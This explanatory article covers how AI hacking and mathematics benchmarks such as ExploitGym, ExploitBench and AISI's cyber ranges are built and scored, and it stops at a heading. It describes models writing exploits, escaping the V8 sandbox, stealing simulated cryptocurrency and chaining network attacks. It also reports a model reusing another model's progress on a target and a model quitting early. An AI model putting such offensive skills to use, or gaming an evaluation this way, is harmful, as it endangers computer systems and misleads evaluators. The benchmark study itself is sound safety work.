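# How benchmarks of AI hacking skill and mathematical reasoning are built, and how good they are

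## What does a capability benchmark measure?

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do and compare it with other models. Benchmarks exist for many subjects, such as medical knowledge, programming and translation. Those for hacking and mathematics get unusual attention because people read the scores as evidence of how much damage a model could do to computer systems, or help someone else do, and to what extent it could carry out research. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) notes that such scores also appear in regulatory filings.

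### Items, scorers and scaffolds

Each task in a benchmark is called an item. An item consists of instructions, a criterion for success, and sometimes files or a running computer system. A scorer decides whether the model met the criterion. The scorer can be a program that compares answers, a second model that reads the output, or a human expert.

In the simplest design, the model receives one prompt and returns one reply. Most hacking tests let the model act over many turns, which requires a scaffold (many developers say "harness"), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that evaluating an "agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

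The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of items the model solves in one attempt each. Some developers instead report pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts, which is never lower than pass@1.

A benchmark can lose its usefulness through saturation or through contamination. Saturation is the point at which the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Contamination is a model's having met an item or its solution before or during the test, for instance on a web page in its training data. Esposito and Zhang put both into one expression for how well an item separates the strongest models:

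d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the item and c is the ability of the strongest models. The function φ peaks where the two are equal and falls away on either side, so an item that every model solves or every model fails contributes little. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. At z = 1 the item contributes nothing. Esposito and Zhang assume this form rather than estimating it from data, but it shows why a perfect score is hard to interpret. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench means that it solved every item, but a reader can't tell from that score how much harder the items could have been before it failed.

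### Why hacking and mathematics?

In hacking, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could abuse. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organiser hides a string of text, the flag, behind one or more vulnerabilities, and a player proves success by retrieving it. CTFs began as training and sport for human hackers. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a player can attempt a whole attack, from first entry to final goal.

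A mathematics item may require a single number or a proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software that checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows.

Hacking and mathematics suit automatic scoring because a program can compare a retrieved flag with the planted one, or a submitted number with the correct one, and return the same verdict every time. This removes most of the argument over whether the model succeeded, but the program checks only the result, not how the model reached it, and a correct number can be a lucky guess. Most intellectual work is harder to score. Experts may disagree about whether a market report is complete, as Anthropic's guide notes, and the best automated judge of whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing is usually another language model.

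Scores in the two fields also have to be interpreted differently, because a mathematical answer is right or wrong for everyone, while an attack's success depends on the target's software version, configuration and defences, and perhaps on whether someone is watching. If a model solves 60% of the hacking items, that result is therefore specific to the systems that the test's designers chose to build.

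In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project at Stanford, Ho ran four models against two simulated targets, a business website and the control system of a water-treatment plant, and counted how many of the known flaws each model reported. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 on the website and 2 of 10 in the plant, while Claude Haiku found 7 of 11 and 8 of 10, so the order of the two models depends on the target. Each model had only one thirty-minute run at each target, and chance may account for part of the reversal. A count of flaws also doesn't measure whether the target kept working. During Claude Haiku's run, the water plant passed only 17% of the automatic checks for normal operation. A scorer that counted only flaws would still rank that run highest of the eight, though a client who had hired the tester would presumably rate it lower.

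### A score belongs to a whole setup

A model's benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that runs it during the test. The clearest example comes from outside hacking and mathematics, in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model on the same games in two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%. In a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's private reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. Astra scored 96.7% in the second scaffold even with the reasoning setting at "none".

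OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point two months earlier. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once OpenAI switched those features on. A developer has an interest in preferring the scaffold that gives its model a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

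ARC Prize treats Astra's two scores as measuring different things. One measures how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing one kind of score with the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, which is still a very large lead.

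The scaffold's effect on scores varies considerably from test to test. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in one scaffold and 55.4% in another, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tests a revised version of that benchmark, found a much smaller effect. Across three models and three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded. Even the choice of model explained only 2.7%, because most of the variation came from the tasks and from sources that none of these factors captured. Still, one of the three models lost between 5.8 and 7.5 points in one scaffold.

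*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined whether models rank in the same order under different scaffolds. Its measure of agreement ranged from 0.852 on one benchmark to 0.151 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain (0.004 to 0.577). Anyone who attributes a score to the model alone therefore has to show that the scaffold makes little difference on that benchmark.

Evaluation settings can also affect scores on tests that involve no tools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over 16 runs on a set of hard science questions. The developer had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not tell which ones were responsible, because organisations that run benchmarks often do not report the exact prompt and sampling settings.

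A benchmark score depends on the model, the scaffold, the budget (of time, money, text or attempts), the set of items and the scorer.

### Validity, reliability and a 40-item test

Suppose a benchmark has 40 items, each a small program with a vulnerability and a hidden flag. A model, running in some scaffold, retrieves 24 flags, so it scores 60%. What can we conclude about its skill at hacking?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists call this sort of skill a construct, meaning a quantity that nobody can measure directly. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the skill that people take it to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives Denny Borsboom's stricter, causal definition, under which an instrument is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in the measurements. Reliability,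 which is separate from validity, is how consistent the score would be if someone repeated the test.

Reliability is the easier of the two to quantify. Models do not behave identically from run to run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a full rerun of one model on 15 customer-service tasks with nothing changed, and the score went from 11 tasks (73%) to 13 (87%). The choice of items also introduces chance variation. If the 40 programs are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 0.077, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%.

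That second source matters for some claims but not others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. One model may clearly outperform another on these 40 programs without the results showing that it would do better on similar programs.

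Even if chance played no part and the setup solves exactly these 24 items every time, the 60% might overstate the model's skill. Solutions to six of the 24 may have been on the web before training, and the model may have recalled them. Without those six, it solved 18 of 34 items, or 53%. A careless author may also have left some flags where a model can read them without an exploit. The programs may be smaller and tidier than anything in use, so that success on them poorly predicts success on real software.

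The same 60% might understate the skill. If five of the 40 items are broken and no solver could retrieve their flags, the model solved 24 of a possible 35, or 69%. According to Anthropic's guide, when a strong model fails an item in every one of many attempts, the item is usually broken. The model may also have run out of time, or a strict memory limit may have killed a run that would otherwise have succeeded, a problem Anthropic describes in another engineering post. A model trained to decline requests for attacks may also refuse items that it could solve.

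These errors can cancel out. If the test has both six recalled solutions and five broken items, the model solved 18 of the 29 sound items, or 62%, almost exactly its original score. The test would still be a poor one, because the errors would not cancel out for the next model, with its different training data. A thousand reruns would measure very precisely how often this setup retrieves these flags, but they would not remove the leaked and broken items.

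One way to investigate a benchmark's validity is to compare it with other tests. If two benchmarks measure the same skill, models that do better on one should tend to do better on the other (convergent validity), and the agreement should be weaker with tests of unrelated skills (discriminant validity). Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, gives OpenAI's figures for two exploitation tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%. Both models scored much lower on ExploitGym, but Astra led on both tests, as one would expect if ExploitGym were simply harder. Two models from one developer are much too few to establish a correlation, but they do show that a model's exploitation skill can't be given as a percentage without naming the test.

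Validity also depends on how broad a claim the benchmark is used to support. Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, may be a sound test of whether a model can solve problems of that kind. But Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, cautions against taking success on them as evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes adaptability, common sense and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

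### How carefully do benchmark papers treat validity?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined this systematically in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

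| What the paper or benchmark did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the skill or quality under test | 78.2% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

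Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Of the definitions in the papers, 47.8% were of concepts whose meaning is disputed. Five papers in six compared models without estimating how much of the difference was due to chance. This is perhaps the most damaging finding, given how wide the interval was for a test of 40 items.

The review counts what authors did and reported, but it doesn't measure how valid their tests are. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, and a sentence of justification can count as evidence even if it is weak. Coding the papers also involved judgement. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

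Bean and colleagues point out that exams that forbid calculators, such as the American AIME, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though models did markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, a likely sign of contamination. They are more doubtful about treating GSM8K scores as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the questions also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

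The sample leaves out benchmarks that industry laboratories released without peer review. It ends in 2024, so it also leaves out CVE-Bench and CyberGym, two hacking benchmarks from 2025.

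## How are tests of single hacking tasks built?

A test of a single hacking task gives an agent (a model running in a scaffold) one target and one goal. The earliest benchmarks reused puzzles from hacking competitions. In later ones, the agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and in the most recent, it has to turn those flaws into working exploits.

### Competition puzzles

Competition organisers have already written hundreds of hacking puzzles that a program can score, so the easiest way to build a hacking benchmark is to reuse them. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions, and NYU CTF has 200. In a typical task, the agent gets a short description and either some files or the address of a running program, and has to return the flag.

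Because the organiser planted the vulnerability, everyone can be fairly sure that a solution exists. This is an advantage over ordinary software, where it can be hard to tell whether a given flaw can be exploited at all. But the tests are less realistic. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym*, the paper behind one of the newer benchmarks, that these puzzles involve synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small programs. Finding a weakness is much easier in a small program known to contain one than in a web browser that may not.

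### Reproducing known flaws

When developers fix a vulnerability in open-source software, the old code and the patch usually stay public, so researchers can rebuild the vulnerable version and test an agent on it. CyberGym does this with 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The agent gets the vulnerable code and has to write an input, such as a malformed file, that makes the program crash. The scorer runs that input on both the vulnerable version and the patched one. It counts a success only if the vulnerable version crashes and the patched one doesn't, because an input that crashes both has triggered some other fault.

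CyberGym has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, which differ in how much information the agent gets about the flaw in advance. Comparing scores across levels can show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the flaw and how much in triggering it.

CyberGym's collection is so large because it draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by fuzzing. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one causes a crash. Each flaw already had an input known to trigger it and a patch known to fix it, and the designers needed both to check their items.

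CVE-Bench is smaller, with 40 items, and covers serious vulnerabilities in web applications. (CVE is the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities.) The agent attacks a running copy of the application and has to cause actual harm, such as reading a protected file or copying a database. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that exploiting a web application is essentially a single step, so such a test can record little between success and failure.

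An earlier comparison of seven models by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests that Cybench and CVE-Bench don't measure quite the same thing. Two of the models nearly tied on CVE-Bench, at 65.6% and 66.7%, but scored 73.5% and 46.9% on Cybench, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with 40 items.

A crash shows that an attacker could reach a flaw, but not that the attacker would gain anything by it. Lee and Brumley call crash detection a low bar, and note that a fuzzer can trigger a flaw without any understanding of the program. CyberGym's task of reproducing a reported flaw is still useful to security teams, which have to decide which reports to deal with first. As a measure of how dangerous a model is, though, a crash leaves out most of the difficulty. Anthropic needed a harder test in spring 2026, when it wanted to measure Claude Mythos Preview,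 a model it had withheld from general release partly because of its hacking ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough.

### ExploitGym: from a crash to an exploit

Two benchmarks released in May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, start roughly where CyberGym stops. In ExploitGym, the agent is given an input that already triggers a known vulnerability and must turn it into an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because it is among the most severe outcomes of an attack. University researchers designed the benchmark. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, helped with access to their models and assisted with some experiments.

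The 898 items cover three kinds of target.

| Target | Items | Where the flaws came from |
|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs (ordinary software, such as the video tool FFmpeg) | 520, from 161 projects | OSS-Fuzz, by way of CyberGym, and a public database of flaws that people found by other means |
| V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | 185 | Google's automatic testing and reports from people |
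| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 193 | kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects kernel exploits, and syzbot, an automatic tester |

These records needed a good deal of repair before they could be used as test items. OSS-Fuzz builds its programs with sanitizers, checking tools that stop a program at its first memory error. No exploit could get past that point, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt every userspace program without sanitizers. They left out programs that already let an untrusted script run system commands, since an agent could take the flag from those without exploiting anything. Some flaws in the public database had no triggering input, so the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write one and then checked each result by hand. Using Claude for this probably tilts the selection slightly toward flaws that a Claude model can handle. Each kernelCTF entry came with a complete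 exploit, which the team had to cut down to the part that triggers the flaw.

For V8, the team collected 403 flaws that each had a triggering input and a known patch, and kept the 185 it could validate.

Each item runs in containers, sealed packages that hold a program and everything it needs, so that every agent faces an identical copy of the target. The agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a written description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It can attack the target any number of times within the time limit and can reset the target after a failed attempt. A proxy blocks internet access except to a short list of sites for installing software, partly to stop the agent from looking up an answer.

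The target contains a flag that only code with the forbidden privileges can read. The environment generates a new flag each time, so a model can't have memorised it. Real software often has several flaws, so the agent may retrieve the flag through an easier one than intended. A second agent, the judge, therefore reads the full record of the attempt and decides whether it used the intended vulnerability.

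Wang and colleagues checked the judges against two human experts on 58 attempts. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, while the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted the other two. In most experiments, both judges gave a verdict and people settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge checked the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At the error rate found in the expert check, its mistakes would inflate Mythos Preview's total by at most a few items.

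### What ExploitGym found in May 2026

Wang and colleagues gave each of seven models one attempt of up to two hours at every item. The models usually ran in their own developers' scaffolds, with any developer safety filters off. The target's defences were also off at first. The team then switched those defences on and re-ran each model on the items it had solved.

| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | All 898 | Still solved with defences on |
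|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The best result, 157, is 17.5% of the items. With defences on, it falls to 45, or 5%. These defences are standard in modern software. One loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on fixed addresses. Another, the V8 sandbox, isolates the part of memory that holds a web page's objects. The last column is the best guide to what a model could do to a well-maintained computer, although even there the agent starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it.

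The fall from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of the defences somewhat, because the re-run included only items the model had already solved once. Agents don't succeed every time, so the model would presumably have failed some of those items on a second attempt even with the defences off. Re-running the same items with the defences on and off would have been a fairer comparison.

The defences also mattered more for some targets than for others. With them on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 38 to 17 on V8, but from 107 to 25 on userspace programs. The ranking of the two leading models also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel items to Mythos Preview's 12 without the defences, and 8 to 3 with them. Wang and colleagues regard success on the kernel as an especially strong sign of advanced skill, because the kernel's behaviour varies widely between versions and an attacker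 can observe little of what goes wrong. If they are right, the overall totals understate GPT-5.5's skill.

In one item, the supplied input was a five-line file that caused a failure only in a special build of V8 meant for developers. The ordinary build just gave a harmless error message, so a crash test run on it would have recorded nothing from that file. GPT-5.4 found a way to exploit the underlying flaw in the ordinary build and retrieved the flag. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer retrieve it.

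Low totals are harder to interpret than high ones because the benchmark measures persistence and willingness as well as skill. A model that gives up or refuses counts the same in the totals as one that tries and fails. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer items than the older Opus 4.6, and in its recorded runs it often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable. It may sometimes have been right, since Wang and colleagues don't have a proven exploit for every item, and some may be impossible. GPT-5.4 refused 36 items and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

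### ExploitBench: a ladder of sixteen steps

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench has only 41 items, all of them flaws in V8, and keeps on every defence that V8 normally ships with. Experts know or strongly suspect that each flaw is exploitable, which reduces the risk of impossible items. The agent gets the patch, which shows where the flaw was, but no input that triggers it, the reverse of what it gets in ExploitGym.

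V8 is a hard target. It runs in Chrome, Edge and many other programs, and security researchers have studied it for years. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. The choice of target is narrow, and Brumley acknowledged to Infosecurity Magazine, in *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), that a model which does well here would not necessarily do as well against a web application.

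The main novelty is the scoring, in which Lee and Brumley divide the path from a known flaw to full control into 16 steps, grouped into five tiers, and give credit for each step the agent demonstrates. For each tier, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model got at least one step on, for four of the nine models. The top tier's two steps are shown separately.

| What the agent demonstrates | Steps | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
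|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its input reaches the patched code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Its input triggers the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| It gains some control of memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| It gains information or control outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It redirects what the program does next | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It runs code of its own choosing | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

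A program checks every step, with no model as judge. For the lower steps, it mainly compares the vulnerable version with the patched one, much as CyberGym's scorer does. For the higher steps, it sets a challenge. For example, to test whether an agent can read protected memory, it puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It runs the check three times, with new values and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the agent's code passes all three. An answer copied from a published exploit, or observed in one round and pasted in, fails in the next round.

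These checks always give the same verdict on the same submission, while a model judge may not. But they depend on details of V8, so a ladder for another program would need new checks. ExploitGym's flag works on any target, so Wang and colleagues could cover 161 projects and a kernel with one scheme. Lee and Brumley themselves consider the flag better for finding out how many flaws lead to any kind of code execution.

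They also fixed the versions of all the software that V8 depends on. Otherwise, a component downloaded next year may differ from today's, and the flaw may behave differently.

The budget and the counting rule differ too. Each agent gets 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The budget is set in turns because a time limit would penalise models whose providers respond slowly. The agent gets three attempts at each flaw, and the table counts anything it demonstrated in at least one of them. Mythos Preview's 18 is therefore closer to a pass@3 result than to ExploitGym's single-attempt totals. It typically succeeded in two out of three attempts at the flaws it fully exploited.

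Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure, 21 of 41. They add a second set of runs, in which the test software sent reminders to an agent that had stalled, stopped early or used up most of its turns. Lee and Brumley report that GPT-5.5 reached full code execution on one flaw, in OpenAI's own scaffold, while Cheng and colleagues count two from the public leaderboard.

### What partial credit reveals

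If ExploitBench recorded only full code execution, eight of the nine models would have scored zero in the main set of runs. The ladder shows that those eight were not equally far from success. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 flaws but got no further with any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control of memory on 16 flaws, more than GPT-5.5 did, but never escaped the sandbox. GPT-5.5 escaped it on two flaws, and on one of them it completed every step except the last. These differences are valuable to anyone who wants warning before a model becomes dangerous.

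The ladder also shows where models get stuck. Most of the publicly available models that gained control inside the sandbox got no further, so the sandbox seems to be what stopped them. Lee and Brumley considered whether the models had run out of turns. The evidence against this is that failed runs ended with widely varying amounts of the budget left, and that Mythos Preview got through the sandbox with the same 300 turns.

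On these 41 flaws, a crash test would have given Kimi K2.6 a score of about 39% for triggering the flaw, while it scored 0% for full exploitation. Both figures are correct, but reading the 39% as a rate of successful attacks would be badly misleading.

An averaged ladder score can mislead in the same way. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the developer of Kimi K2.6. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but reached full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If 32% is the average share of the 16 steps, it comes to about five steps per flaw. The two lowest tiers alone contain five steps, two of which require little more than reading the patch. The average counts each step equally, though the steps differ greatly in difficulty and seriousness.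 In Mythos Preview's successful runs, for example, the agent usually had control inside the sandbox by about turn 60 but didn't finish until somewhere between turn 110 and turn 200.

For this reason a ladder score is best reported tier by tier, as Lee and Brumley do in their main results. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* leads instead with average scores, 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average was a little over half of Mythos Preview's, but the same article reports that it fully exploited only 2 flaws, while Mythos Preview fully exploited 21.

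Tests can also be scored in money. Anthropic's SCONE-bench has agents attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and scores them by the value they steal in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues describe a version with 12 contracts, all with attacks reported after the tested models' training data ended. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. A dollar total is easy to understand, but it gives more weight to contracts that happened to hold more money. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the lead to the fact that only Mythos Preview exploited every contract, so missing a single contract can change the total considerably.

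### Scores since September 2026

ExploitBench separated the best models for less than four months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, though OpenAI notes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did so with a level of access to hacking skills that ordinary users don't have. If OpenAI kept the published scoring, the result shows that all 41 items can be solved. This was far from obvious beforehand. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview took a flaw much further than experienced exploit researchers had expected.

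OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of ExploitBench's older vulnerabilities, so it built an internal version from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

The 100% and 39% figures probably measure different things, so the drop between them is not a reliable estimate of contamination. OpenAI describes the results on the newer flaws as rates of full code execution, whereas the ordinary ExploitBench score gives credit for every step of the ladder. Estimating contamination would require Astra's rate of full code execution on the old flaws, counted in the same way over the same number of attempts. Even then, the newer flaws might be harder. The comparison between Astra and Sol is safer because both faced the same 20 newer flaws. Astra's lead there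 suggests that its advantage over Sol did not come only from remembering old flaws.

ExploitGym still leaves room for higher scores. According to the figures Willison gives, Astra scored 42.4%, well over twice the 17.5% that Mythos Preview reached in May. The size of that improvement is uncertain unless OpenAI tested Astra under the same conditions, with a single two-hour attempt at each item and the defences off.

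## How are whole attacks tested on simulated networks?

ExploitGym and ExploitBench give the agent one program to attack. Breaking into a company usually takes many steps across several computers, and an agent that can do every step separately may still fail to combine them. A cyber range tests the whole sequence on a simulated network.

### What single tasks miss

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test particular skills in isolation. A real attack links dozens of steps across many computers and can take human experts days or weeks.

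An agent that rarely fails a single step can still fail most long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the agent notices each failure and gets one more try, its chance at each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing rises to about 92%. A second try may help less in a real attack, because an agent that has misunderstood the network may well make the same mistake twice, and on a defended network a failed attempt can set off an alarm. Still, two agents with the same score on single tasks could perform very differently on a whole attack if only one of them recovers from its mistakes.

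Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, has seen this kind of failure. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between routes or fix problems they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But these failures seem to show that such tests overestimate it, since a model that can't connect the steps is less dangerous than its single-task scores suggest.

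Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averages 94% on single tasks that simulate parts of a network attack, but only 27% on multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averages 100% and 59%. The need to chain steps together may not explain the whole drop, because the scenarios may also contain harder individual steps. The scenarios still separate the two models much more clearly than the single tasks, where both models score near 100%.

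### The parts of a range

Experts build a range by setting up a network of hosts (computers), services (programs that answer requests from other computers, such as a database or login server) and vulnerabilities. AISI arranges these into a chain, so that each step gives the agent something it needs for a later one.

The designers also choose a starting position and an objective. AISI's first ranges give the agent access to the network from the start, so a completed run doesn't show that the model could have got in from outside. The objective has to be something a scorer can check, such as obtaining particular data.

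Few agents complete a long chain, so designers usually give partial credit for reaching milestones along the way. These milestones serve the same purpose as ExploitBench's 16 steps, and an average over them can mislead in the same way.

The network also has to return to its original state between attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made against the same target. In a range, that would give the second model credit for the first one's work.

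### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details and moving between computers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes how the steps fall into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. The agent runs in a simple scaffold with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

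"Cooling Tower" has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, meaning the computers that run physical machinery.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete runs.

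Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI warned against concluding from this that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the part of the range that is ordinary office computing. In any range built as a single chain, an agent that fails an early step can't show what it can do on later ones unless the designers also run the later parts separately.

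AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is easier to interpret, since even one completion shows that a model can complete it.

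The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. This is plausible for ranges in particular, because keeping track of a long plan and noticing when it has gone wrong are not specifically hacking skills.

Both ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise the agent for actions that would set off security alerts, which made them easier to attack. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough to tell the most capable models apart, and a month later models had completed both ranges. RAND's researchers likewise recommend testing models against active defenders.

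### Irregular's scenarios

To make CyScenarioBench realistic, Irregular starts from real incidents and works out what the attackers decided at each point and what constrained them. It turns this into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires, and then builds a new environment around the tree. Some scenarios include recordings of meetings, monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees who respond to attempts to deceive them.

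With the tree, Irregular can test a single task, a branch of several steps, or a full campaign with several possible routes. It also records how a model fails, for example by choosing the wrong branch or losing track of what it has already done. Irregular admits that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

Irregular reports that Astra's average success rate was 59%, and that it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The average is the better guide if an attacker gets only one chance, and the second score is better if failed attempts have little consequence. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to prevent contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are sound.

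If a range's designers have planned the attack and planted the flaws that make it work, completing the range is weak evidence that a model can devise a new strategy, however realistic the range is. OpenAI considers that ability when deciding whether a model's hacking ability is "Critical", the level that Sol did not reach. A model qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal, or if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems.

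### Zero Energy

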